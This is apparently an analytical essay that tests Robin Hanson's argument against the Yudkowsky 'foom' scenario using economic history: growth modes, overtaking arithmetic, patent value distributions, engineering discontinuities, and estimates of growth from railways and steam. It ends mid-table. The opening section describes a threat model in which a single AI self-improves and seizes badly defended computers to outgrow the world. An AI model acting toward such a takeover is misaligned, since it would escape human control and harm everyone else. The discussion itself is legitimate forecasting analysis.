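# Has any innovation accelerated growth for only one small part of the world?

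## The claim and how to test it

The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. It took roughly nine hundred years to double during the farming era, and something like a quarter of a million years when everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that nearly all innovations are tiny next to the world economy, and that only three events (the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry) suddenly and permanently raised its growth rate. Each time, he argues, large parts of the existing world sped up together. He concludes that there is no precedent for a single artificial intelligence (AI) project suddenly accelerating from negligible to stronger than everyone else combined.

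The conclusion is about AI. The premise is about history, and one can check it.

### What Hanson was arguing against

The argument grew out of a 2008 dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who then shared a blog with Hanson. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) reasoned that an AI able to rewrite its own thinking methods feeds its output back into its input, much as an investor uses the interest from bonds to buy more bonds. He expected such a loop either to peter out or to go "FOOM", because growth slow enough for people to keep up with would need an improbably exact law of diminishing returns. One of his other reasons was that an AI might suddenly gain far more hardware, for instance by taking over badly defended computers on the internet. In the debate, "foom" came to mean one AI system growing very quickly from negligible to more capable than everything else.

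That scenario is both fast and local, and Hanson mostly disputes that it would be local. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which collects their exchange, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. He described the scenario as about sixty doublings of capability in about a week. Yudkowsky answered that a week was too short for the whole climb. He expected some years of work up to a critical point and a steep rise after it, and he thought a foom that took two years would support his argument just as well.

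Sixty doublings in two years is one doubling every twelve days. Hanson's own extrapolation from history has the entire world economy doubling about every two weeks after the next transition, so the two men are not far apart on how fast growth could be. They differ on whether one small project could grow at that pace while everybody else carried on as before. This report calls that a local acceleration, meaning a lasting rise in the growth rate of one small group, firm, country or region while the rest of the world keeps its old rate. In his later book *The Age of Em*, excerpted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), Hanson writes that one small team and its AI would have to become better than the rest of the world combined at innovating, or at stealing, within days to months.

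In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), Hanson argues that many dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but the overall growth rate has jumped and stayed up only three times. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor, but new factors are so common that he thinks novelty is a poor reason to expect a fourth jump. He calls this a "useful if weak" prior, though it is a separate question whether three events can support even that. He adds that the gains were spread more equally each time. Yudkowsky had complained that arguments of this kind turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the set of past cases it prefers. Hanson replied that he claims no hidden law of history and only prefers categories that economists have already tried out on real growth.

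*Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum, argues that innovations usually have small effects because of diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them improves the tractor only a little. An economy is a system of such systems, with more parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve even more smoothly. The innovations behind farming and industry were exceptions, and on Hanson's account they were far more potent than fire, writing or computers.

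Hanson also gave the example of a single team. In the 1960s the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart set out to build tools that would help his group build better tools. The group produced the mouse, working hypertext and video conferencing, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. One failure that he picked himself can't establish that, but it illustrates what he means by a small part of the world failing to break away.

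### Growth modes

The count of three events comes from Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which fits curves to estimates of total world output over the past two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population, on the grounds that consumption per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer ones, based partly on genetic evidence, that put the population two million years ago at about ten thousand. This left him with 54 data points.

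Hanson uses "growth mode" to mean a long period of roughly steady exponential growth that ends when a much faster one begins. A quantity that grows at a steady rate *g* doubles every ln 2 / *g* years, or about 0.69 / *g*, so a mode's speed can be given as a growth rate or a doubling time. Hanson combined the modes in two ways. The simpler was to add four exponentials. The other combined three in a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, in which two modes of size *x* and *y* give a total of (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). With *a* = 1 this is plain addition. The switch to the faster mode is abrupt when *a* is large and gradual when *a* is near zero.

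| Mode | Doubling time, CES fit | Began to dominate | Doubling time, sum of four | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| (no clear interpretation) | – | – | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

The two fits are about equally good, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. A single hyperbolic curve, which accelerates continuously instead of in steps, is off by 10%. The doubling times for hunting and farming are nearly the same in both fits, but the one for industry differs greatly because, in the CES fit, the world is still in the middle of a long, slow transition (*a* is 0.094 for industry and 2.4 for farming). The observed doubling time for industry is about fifteen years, which is the safer figure to use. If the next jump in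 speed were as large as one of the earlier ones, the doubling time under the CES fit would be 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

*A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, describes the paper as the main attempt the post's author knows of to ask whether a still faster mode could follow. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had written a formal paper on the subject himself, thought the data so bad that fancy mathematics may add little to verbal debate. Rough speeds are enough here, because whether the farming economy doubled in 800 years or 1,000 makes no difference to who grew and who didn't.

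Hanson pictures each new mode of growth as a small sector inside the old economy. The sector grows at its own fast rate from the beginning and keeps that rate until it has become nearly the whole economy. He describes farming this way in IEEE Spectrum. He writes that a few of the roughly four million people alive ten thousand years ago settled down to farm, and their communities soon accounted for most of the world's population.

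A small part of the world grew some 250 times faster than the rest and ended up as almost all of it, which looks like a counterexample to Hanson's own claim. The claim survives only if the growing part kept taking in new members, so that the farmers of 3000 BC were largely descended from people who had copied farming from others. In his 2011 in-person debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson described the farming transition this way, as a roughly even split between first farmers spreading out and locals who copied them and interbred with them. The test should therefore track the share of the world held by the group that started first, together with its descendants. The share that uses the group's invention will nearly always go from small to large, so it can't show whether the growth was local.

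### How small is one small part?

"One tiny part of the world" could mean a person, a firm, a country, a continent or a species, and whether the claim fits history depends on which one is meant.

The Industrial Revolution is the clearest case. In the 2011 debate Hanson said that Edinburgh gained some advantage from being there at the start but did not take over the world, while Northern Europe came closer to doing so. Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) says that Western Europe seems to have gained as a unit, so Britain gained little relative to its neighbours, while the region as a whole gained substantially on outsiders.

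The claim is meaningful only if the units are fixed in advance. If the unit is chosen afterward as whichever region accelerated together, then almost by definition no smaller unit broke away. For industry, fixing the units means measuring a city, a country and a continent separately, and giving each one's share of the world at the start.

Yudkowsky and Hanson hardly disagree about takeovers by whole species and forms of life. Yudkowsky's precedents are the origin of life, in which one first replicator became the ancestor of everything now living, and the arrival of human minds. He expressly left out farming and industry. Hanson accepted this history. He wrote that our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any others on Earth, and he described the introduction of humans as a case where one group displaced all the rest because the groups had little way to share technology or otherwise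 help each other. Since Hanson accepts that local takeover has happened at this level, his claim has to be about smaller units that can trade with, copy and steal from their neighbours. An AI firm looks like such a unit, though Yudkowsky would say that an AI that redesigns itself looks more like a new species.

### Four measurements

The motion at the 2011 debate asked whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry did. That is a question about shares, and it suggests what to measure in each historical case:

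1. The starting share: the fraction of the world that the group held when its growth sped up. "The world" means total population for humans and farmers, and total output for industry.
2. The excess growth rate: the group's growth rate minus that of everyone else.
3. The length of the lead: how long the excess lasted before others grew about as fast.
4. The largest share of the world that the group ever reached.

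A case supports Hanson if the group started with a large share of the world, or if its faster growth faded while its share was still modest. A case counts against him if a group that started with a tiny share kept growing faster than the rest until it made up most of the world.

The four numbers can also be checked against one another, because any three roughly determine the fourth. If a group's share rises by more than its growth can explain, the group must have gained some other way, most obviously by taking what others already had.

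### The arithmetic of overtaking

Let the leader have size *L* and the rest of the world size *R*, and let them grow at steady rates *gL* and *gR*. The ratio between them then changes as

*L*(*t*) / *R*(*t*) = (*L*₀ / *R*₀) × exp((*gL* − *gR*) *t*).

The leader holds half the world when this ratio reaches 1. If the leader starts with 1%, the rest of the world is 99 times its size, so reaching half requires (*gL* − *gR*) *t* = ln 99 ≈ 4.6. With one extra percentage point of growth a year, that takes about 460 years. If the rest of the world barely grows, the leader must double about 6.6 times (ln 99 / ln 2).

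| Starting share | Years to half, 1 extra point a year | Years to half, 10 extra points a year | Leader's doublings, if the rest stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 | 22 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 460 | 46 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 690 | 69 | 10.0 |
| One in a million | 1,380 | 138 | 19.9 |

The starting share matters less than one might expect. A group ten thousand times smaller needs only three times as long. Being tiny is therefore not much of an obstacle in itself to taking over the world, and an argument against foom that rests only on the project's small size is weak. The hard part is sustaining the faster growth. Growing two percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world for fifty years would be impressive for any country, but it would raise a 1% share to only about 2.7%.

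If the rest of the world is also growing, at a rate *gR* below the leader's rate *gL*, the leader needs more doublings, and the figures in the last column are multiplied by *gL* / (*gL* − *gR*). A leader growing at 3% a year while the rest of the world grows at 2% would have to double about twenty times to go from a 1% share to half.

Hanson's growth modes give a benchmark for how quickly a region would have pulled ahead if only its growth had accelerated. Suppose a country with 1% of world output had started doubling its output every 15 years, the industrial rate, while everyone else kept doubling theirs about every 900 years, the farming rate. The country would have reached half of world output in about a century. By the same calculation, a band of first farmers with 1% of the world's people, surrounded by foragers who never copied them, would have taken about 6,000 years to reach half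 of the world's population.

### The lead in doublings

Years are a bad unit for comparing leads across eras, since a century was almost nothing to early farmers and is a very long time now. A better one divides the lag, meaning the time by which a follower trails the leader on the same path, by the leader's doubling time:

lead in doublings = lag / leader's doubling time.

The lead is the number of times the leader doubles before the follower starts growing. A lead of *n* doublings multiplies the leader's size relative to the follower by 2^*n* if the follower doesn't grow in the meantime. Once the follower grows at the same rate, the ratio stops changing.

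At industrial speed, with a doubling time of fifteen years, a thirty-year lead is two doublings. It takes a country from 1% of the world to just under 4% if all the others trail it by the same thirty years. For early farmers, thirty years was about a thirtieth of a doubling, too little for anyone to notice. If the leader instead doubled every two weeks, a lead of only six months would be thirteen doublings, a factor of about 8,000. That would take a group from 1% of the world to nearly 99%, or from one in a million to just under 1%.

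These figures are closer to upper bounds than to forecasts, because followers usually grow too. A follower that can copy a finished method may grow faster than the leader did while inventing it, which would close part of the gap.

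## Patents, papers and technical records: how large innovations usually are

Given the arithmetic of overtaking, the one obvious way for a small group to pull ahead of the world is to make a single discovery so valuable that nobody without it can keep up. How plausible that is depends on how large innovations usually are. Progress is lumpy if most of it comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that a team with a big enough lump might leap far ahead of its rivals, but he answers that, according to a vast literature on innovation, most of the value comes from many small innovations.

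The literature supports him less than he suggests. By most measures of what inventions earn, a small minority account for most of the value. His argument can still hold, but it has to rest on a different claim, that even the biggest single innovation is a small part of the total.

### What a patent is worth

Patents leave the best records. An owner has to pay fees, which usually rise over time, to keep a patent in force, and a sensible owner pays only while he or she expects the patent to earn more than the fee. Economists can therefore estimate what patents were worth from the ages at which owners let them lapse. *Apportioning Value In Patent Portfolio License And Sale Agreements* (Vigil and Zhang, 2022) collects the main results for use in lawsuits. In one of the studies it covers, by Pakes in 1986, the most valuable tenth of patents held 69% of the total value in France, 56% in Britain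 and 47% in Germany, while the less valuable half held between 2% and 7%.

Renewals are little help in estimating what the most valuable patents are worth, though. A renewal shows only that the owner thought the patent was worth the fee, and the fees are low. Renewal data can't distinguish a patent worth twenty thousand marks from one worth a billion, so researchers have to assume a distribution of patent values and estimate the top values from it.

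Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, surveyed owners of German patents applied for in 1977 who had paid the renewal fees, DM 16,075 in all, until the patents expired in 1995. The survey asked for the smallest sum the owner would have accepted for the patent, had they known everything it would earn. They compared these answers with data on university royalties, venture capital investments, the share prices of young technology companies and the estimated profits on new drugs.

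| Sample | Number | Share of value held by top 10% | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents, German inventions | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| German patents, US inventions | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Licences of six US universities, 1991–94 | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups, Venture Economics data | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Start-ups, Horsley Keogh data | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
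| Technology companies after flotation | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs of 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

The last column shows how quickly very large values become rare, and a low number means that a few very large values make up much of the total. If anything, the patent rows understate this concentration, because they leave out patents that lapsed early, most of which were presumably worth little.

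A third measure uses share prices. Vigil and Zhang describe a method by Kogan and colleagues, who took the movement in a company's share price over the three days from the issue of a patent and multiplied the unexplained part by the company's market value. Among 2.8 million US patents from 1926 to 2019, the most valuable tenth held between 52% and 60% of the value in each of four fields. That is lower than most of the survey figures, but the method pulls extreme values towards the average and only covers companies with listed shares.

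All of these measures leave out unpatented inventions, of which *Patenting with the stars* (2023) gives open-source software as an increasingly important example. The measures also leave out an invention's benefits to people other than its owner. That would be a serious defect in a study of world growth, but the owner's private gain is arguably the better measure for judging whether one group can pull ahead, because benefits that spread to everybody speed up growth everywhere.

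### The arithmetic of a heavy tail

A distribution is heavy-tailed if rare, very large values make up much of the total. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of innovations worth more than *v* is

P(*V* > *v*) = (*m* / *v*)^α, for *v* ≥ *m*.

Here *m* is the smallest value and α is the tail exponent from the table above. Innovations ten times as valuable are ten times as rare at α = 1 and a hundred times as rare at α = 2.

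To find how much the most valuable fraction *p* holds, start with the value at which that group begins, *t* = *m* × *p*^(−1/α). If α is above 1, the average innovation is worth α*m* / (α − 1), and the average innovation above the threshold is worth α*t* / (α − 1). The top group's share of the total is *p* times the ratio of those averages:

share = *p* × *t* / *m* = *p*^(1 − 1/α).

The top 1% therefore hold 0.01^(1/2), or 10%, at α = 2. They hold 0.01^(1/6), or 46%, at α = 1.2, and more than half when α is below about 1.18.

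At α = 1 and below, the formula stops working because the average is infinite. Averages from larger and larger samples never settle down, because sooner or later a new value outweighs much of what came before. A single innovation can then make up a large part of the total. When α is below 1, the total of a big sample is on average 1 / (1 − α) times its largest value, however large the sample gets, which is 3.3 times at α = 0.7.

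| Tail exponent α | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% | Typical share of the largest among a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 2.5% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 22% | 4.6% | 0.008% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 0.06% |
| 1.2 | 68% | 46% | about 2% |
| 0.7 | nearly all | nearly all | about a third |

A local acceleration requires one team to make one enormous innovation, so the last column matters most. As α falls from 1.2 to 0.7, the answer changes from one of little practical importance to one that could disrupt the world, and estimates of α fall on both sides of 1.

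Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, estimate the exponent for financial returns at around 0.6 to 1, using Dutch and British patent valuations and Harvard's licence income. They rely partly on the Hill estimator, which uses only the largest values and averages how far, in logarithms, they lie above a cut-off. They warn that the variance, and possibly the mean, of such distributions may not exist. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, conclude that backing many projects does not average the risk away.

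Other tests suggest a less extreme distribution. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, found that a lognormal distribution fitted the valuable German patents better than a Pareto did. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, and the mean is always finite. A Pareto distribution is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, whereas the line for the German patents bends downward at the top. Scherer and colleagues showed by simulation that such a bend can appear in Pareto data if neighbouring patents raise or lower one another's value, so the bend is not conclusive evidence against a Pareto. Silverberg and Verspagen accept that the distributions look roughly lognormal overall, but find the extreme tail too fat for a lognormal.

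Vigil and Zhang fit a lognormal distribution to one group of electronics patents, with a spread of σ = 2.12 in the logarithms. At that spread, the top 10% of patents account for 80% of the value and the top 1% for 42%, about as concentrated as a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2. These shares come from the formula Φ(σ − *z*), which gives the share of the top fraction *p*, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and *z* is the value a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. The largest of a million such patents would typically account for about 0.3% of the value.

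### Small compared with what?

Taken literally, Hanson's statement is wrong for patents. Most innovations are small, but the small ones do not hold most of the value. The most valuable tenth held more than half of the value in every sample in the table except the later drugs, where it held 48%. In the renewal studies that Vigil and Zhang review, the less valuable half of patents contributes at most 8% of the value.

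But "small" can also mean small relative to the economy, which is the sense that matters for overtaking. The most valuable patent in the German survey was worth about a billion marks, less than a tenth of one per cent of West Germany's annual output. For Hanson's argument, it is enough that no single innovation ever makes up much of the total. That holds under a lognormal distribution and under a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2. It does not hold under a Pareto with α = 0.7, though that distribution can't extend to arbitrarily large values, since no patent can earn more than the world produces.

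How quickly the value arrives also matters. Scherer and colleagues followed 110 technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995, a hypothetical $1,000 investment in each would have been worth $534,580 in total, with three companies (Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen) accounting for 39% of it. Almost all of that concentration developed after the initial investment. Among the most valuable quarter of the surviving companies, plus Microsoft, the exponent fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995, and companies often changed rank during that time.

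The pattern resembles a Gibrat process, in which chance multiplies each value up or down a little every month. A long run of these random multiplications produces a lognormal distribution without any single large step. Pass-or-fail risks alone produce far too little inequality to match this pattern. In older data on 16 corporations, a research project had a 57% chance of technical success, a technically successful project had a 65% chance of reaching the market, and a product on the market had a 74% chance of paying off. When Scherer and colleagues simulated these three stages for 156 firms with equal prospects, the top tenth took only 24% of the profits.

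So a very valuable innovation need not be sudden. Early success was also a poor guide to later success. Nineteen companies had a rising share price in their first three years and a statistically significant link between that early trend and what followed. The trend reversed for 13 of them and continued for six. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a share price already includes the growth that investors expect, so a company that grows exactly as fast as expected may show no trend.

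### Citations

Hanson's favourite evidence is citation counts. He quotes an article in *Science* reporting that the counts for papers in most disciplines follow the same curve, roughly a lognormal, once one divides each paper's count by the average for its discipline and year. He argues that if some fields advanced in much larger lumps than others, their citations should be lumpier too. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of artificial intelligence, he adds that the few most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations.

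Direct comparison shows that citations are a poor measure of value for the most valuable patents. Silverberg and Verspagen estimated tail exponents of 3 to 5 for patent citations, against 0.6 to 1 for returns. In a pure Pareto distribution with exponents of 3 to 5, the top 1% would hold under 5% of the total. Someone who measured the lumpiness of patents by citations would therefore conclude that Hanson was right, while someone who measured it by returns would conclude the opposite.

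The gap between the two exponents implies that large differences in patents' value appear as small differences in citations. If the more valuable patents are also the more cited ones, and value grows as some power *k* of citations, then the exponent for value is the exponent for citations divided by *k*. Taking 4 for citations and 0.8 for value gives *k* = 5, so a patent with twice the citations is worth about 32 times as much.

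Citation counts have other faults. Older patents have had more time to collect citations, and patent examiners add some that the inventor never saw. Papers gain citations partly because they already have many, which might produce much the same curve in every field whatever the real size of the discoveries. Hanson considered a similar objection in a later addition to his post. He allowed that citations might reflect only an advance's rank within its field, but thought this unlikely. However, we would expect similar curves across disciplines if citing habits produced them, so the similarity is weak evidence that the discoveries themselves are equally lumpy.

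### Jumps in technical performance

Engineering records avoid both prices and citations. One can ask how far the tallest building or the fastest ship departed from the trend before it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, did this for 38 trends in 21 areas. It calls a departure a discontinuity and measures it in years of earlier progress:

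size of jump = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly progress − years since the last value.

If a measure rose by 2 a year until it reached 600, then rose to 800 over the next five years, the last 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. They took five, so this counts as a jump of 95 years. The researchers counted every jump of more than ten years, and called it large if it exceeded a hundred. They called a jump robust if they judged by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

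The study found 88 jumps of more than ten years of progress, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all 14.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
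| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
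| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | highest working temperature | 140 |

These numbers considerably overstate the size of the innovations. Measuring an advance in years of earlier progress makes it look larger when that progress was slow. The tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen, so almost any ambitious building would have registered as an enormous jump. The result also depends on which curve one extends. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that warships had been following. Each measure also covers only one feature of a technology. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

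Some jumps in a record came from steady progress that the record had not captured. Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already fly about as fast as the ocean liners of 1909, but not nearly far enough to cross an ocean. Aeroplanes improved for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. When one could finally fly across the Atlantic, all the gains in speed since 1903 entered the record at once.

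The sample is also unsuitable for estimating how common jumps are. AI Impacts (2019) reports gathering about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, online questions and a bounty, and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs. The group had no formal procedure for choosing among the suggestions, and left about fifty unfinished or untouched. The 32% of trends with at least one large, robust jump is therefore roughly an upper limit for technology in general.

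Even in this sample, large robust jumps accounted for an average of only 14% of the progress in a trend, or 38% in the trends that had one. This is better evidence for Hanson than the patents are. Grace also found that jumps were most common in secondary features of products, such as the size of ships. Trends in those features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Designers can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others, and the results were not always worthwhile. The Great Eastern never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles high, but it was too inaccurate to reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Several famous inventions produced no clear jump, including penicillin, measured by deaths from syphilis.

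Another of Grace's findings fits his view less well. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those the change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors went from rising by 0.41 degrees a year to rising by 5.7. The number of books doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, lasting accelerations are quite common within a single technology, and the reason jumps in world growth are rare must be that an economy averages over thousands of technologies.

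A technology can also speed up without its inventor speeding up. By 1988, a year after the jump in superconductors, discoveries in similar materials had raised the record temperature from just over 90 degrees above absolute zero to around 125, so the first discovery held the record only briefly.

Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, are more sceptical than AI Impacts. They argue that nobody had demonstrated a statistically reliable discontinuity in performance, because a fast-improving technology will seem to jump wherever records are missing. This objection somewhat weakens the case for the early cotton gins in the AI Impacts collection, where the researchers themselves suspected missing data. It does little to weaken the case for the telegraph, since nobody had an unrecorded way of sending a message from London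 to New York in a day.

### Short bursts among electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied the timing of progress with a much larger data set of about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. They picked 29 capabilities by hand, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year they took the level that only the best 1% of that year's products reached, and defined the frontier as the highest such level so far. They counted a rise in the frontier of more than about 26% as an advance, so three advances of the minimum size would double a capability.

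Most advances were brief, with 49 of 63 episodes lasting a single observed year. For the 73 advances with data for the next two years, the first step accounted for an average of 79% of the three-year gain, measured in logarithms.

This evidence for lumpy progress looks strong partly because of the definitions used. A capability that improved by a steady 20% a year would never register an advance, however much it improved in total. Every three-year window is defined to begin with an advance, so its first year will always show rapid progress. Where years are missing from the data, several years of progress can also appear as one step. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge most of this, and say that the case for a punctuated pattern still needs a comparison with models of smooth progress. They also could not predict the steps from the surrounding market. When they added twenty facts about competing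 products and manufacturers to a forecast based on the frontier's own history, the forecast got worse.

The bursts also didn't improve most products on the market. For a typical capability, only about 1.5% of the products on offer were at least 75% as good as the frontier. A better component can therefore exist for years without replacing the ordinary ones, perhaps because most buyers don't need the extra performance or would have to redesign something to get it. These figures count catalogue entries, not sales, so they can't show who earned what.

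### Beyond the largest value in the sample

The innovations that would matter most for a local acceleration are larger than any in these records, and a fitted curve is least reliable at those sizes. For the electronics patents, Vigil and Zhang's lognormal curve and a Pareto curve with α = 1.11 both pass through the two published values, at the 95th and 99th percentiles. Those values therefore give no basis for choosing between the curves, which soon diverge above the 99th percentile.

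| How rare the patent is | Value under the lognormal | Value under the Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 1 | 1 |
| One in a million | 170 | 3,900 |
| One in a billion | 2,400 | 1,900,000 |

The values are multiples of the value of the patent at the 99th percentile. For a one-in-a-billion patent, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 800. More data near the top of the distribution would help, but such data are always scarce. The exponents for drugs in the samples of Scherer and colleagues are based on only 17 and 23 products, and the exponent for floated companies is based on 13 companies.

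A better fit would solve only part of the problem, because the largest events may come from a different process than the ordinary ones. A curve fitted to record building heights before the pyramids would have given the Pyramid of Djoser almost no chance of being built. Before 1986, physicists thought their best theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, but within two years a new class of materials worked at three times that temperature. In both cases, the old data reflected what people could do with the old methods.

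Another approach is to count patents instead of using curves. None of the 2.8 million US patents in the share-price data made its owner richer than the rest of the world combined. When something has not happened in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3 / *n*. For these patents, that limit is roughly one in 930,000, or about three in the next 2.8 million. Nobody believes the rate is anywhere near that high, but the reasons come from what people know about economies, not from the patent counts.

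## Steam, railways and computers: how much growth one technology added

An invention's wider benefits, which patent values leave out, could let its home country pull away from the rest of the world even if the patent owner earned little. Steam, railways, electricity and computers are the most likely single technologies to have done this, if any did. Economic historians have estimated how much each added to growth, and most of their estimates are well under one percentage point a year.

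### American railways in 1890

The older of the two main methods measures a technology's social saving, the extra cost of doing the same work with the next best technology. For railways, whose main rivals were boats, Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, writes it as

social saving = (price by water − price by rail) × quantity carried by rail.

If railways carry 100 million tons at $2 a ton and boats would have charged $5, the social saving is $300 million. This figure normally overstates the benefit to shippers, because at $5 a ton they would have shipped less and done something else with the money.

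The economic historian Robert Fogel published the most famous calculation of this kind in 1964. He asked what the United States would have lost in 1890 if farmers had depended on boats and wagons to move their produce. He put the loss at about $73 million for long hauls between regions, mostly because boats were slow and canals froze in winter. He put it at about $248 million for short hauls from the farm to the nearest market, much of it the value of land he assumed farmers would have abandoned because it was too far from water. The total was $321 million, or 2.7% of a national output of about $12 billion. An economy growing at 4% a year adds that much in eight months.

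Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, replaced Fogel's assumption about abandoned land with an estimate. They calculated each county's "market access", which is roughly the sum of the populations of all other counties, with each one counting for less the more it costs to trade with it:

market access of county *o* = Σ *N_d* × *τ_od*^(−θ).

Here *N_d* is the population of county *d*, *τ_od* is the cost of trade between the two counties, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. A new railway line in Ohio can change market access in Iowa, so this measure captures effects that a comparison of counties with and without railways would miss. They used the relation between market access and land prices to estimate that removing the railways would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%, and that extra canals or better roads could have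 made up little of the loss.

That comes to only 3.2% of national output, though it sounds much worse than Fogel's result. The two figures are consistent if the annual return on farmland was about 5% of output. Donaldson and Hornbeck therefore disagree with Fogel mainly about how easily canals could have replaced railways, and hardly at all about the total.

*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) challenges Fogel's estimate more seriously. Fogel's method assumes that the rest of the economy is efficient, so that an extra dollar of labour or materials produces an extra dollar of output. In American manufacturing it produced more, perhaps because firms charged a markup or could not borrow enough to expand. When railways encouraged factories to expand, the country gained the difference between the value of the extra output and the cost of the extra inputs, so the social saving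 is no longer an upper limit. With the national population held fixed, Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate an additional loss of 5.5% without railways, which roughly triples Fogel's total. If they instead assume that the population would have been small enough to keep living standards the same, the loss is 27%.

| Estimate | Loss without railways, 1890 | Points of growth a year over 60 years |
|---|---|---|
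| Fogel | 2.7% | 0.05 |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | 3.2% | 0.05 |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | 8.2% | 0.14 |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller population | 27% | 0.5 |

The last column spreads each loss evenly over the sixty years from 1830, about when the first American lines opened. Part of the 27% is output that immigrants would otherwise have produced elsewhere. That part is a gain for the United States but not for the world as a whole, and it counts here because the test is based on shares of the world. So the estimates are consistent with one technology having added half a percentage point a year to the growth of a large, sparsely populated country that was attracting immigrants.

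Most of the benefit of American railways went to people other than their owners. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the capital in these railways returned 48% a year to society, and that the owners captured 7% of that return.

### Steam in Britain

A social saving compares two worlds in a single year. Growth accounting instead divides a country's actual growth among its sources. Output per worker can rise because each worker has more capital, or because the same labour and capital produce more. Economists call the second source total factor productivity (TFP):

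growth of output per worker = *s* × growth of capital per worker + growth of TFP,

where *s* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. To isolate one technology, one multiplies the growth of its own capital per worker by the share of income which that capital earns, then adds the growth of TFP in its own industry multiplied by the industry's share of output.

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates how much steam added to British growth. Between 1850 and 1870, railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year and earned 2.1% of national income, which added 0.12 percentage points a year to growth. Railways also became 3.5% more productive each year and made up 4% of output, which added another 0.14 points. The total of 0.26 points is the paper's largest estimate for either use of steam in any period.

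| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
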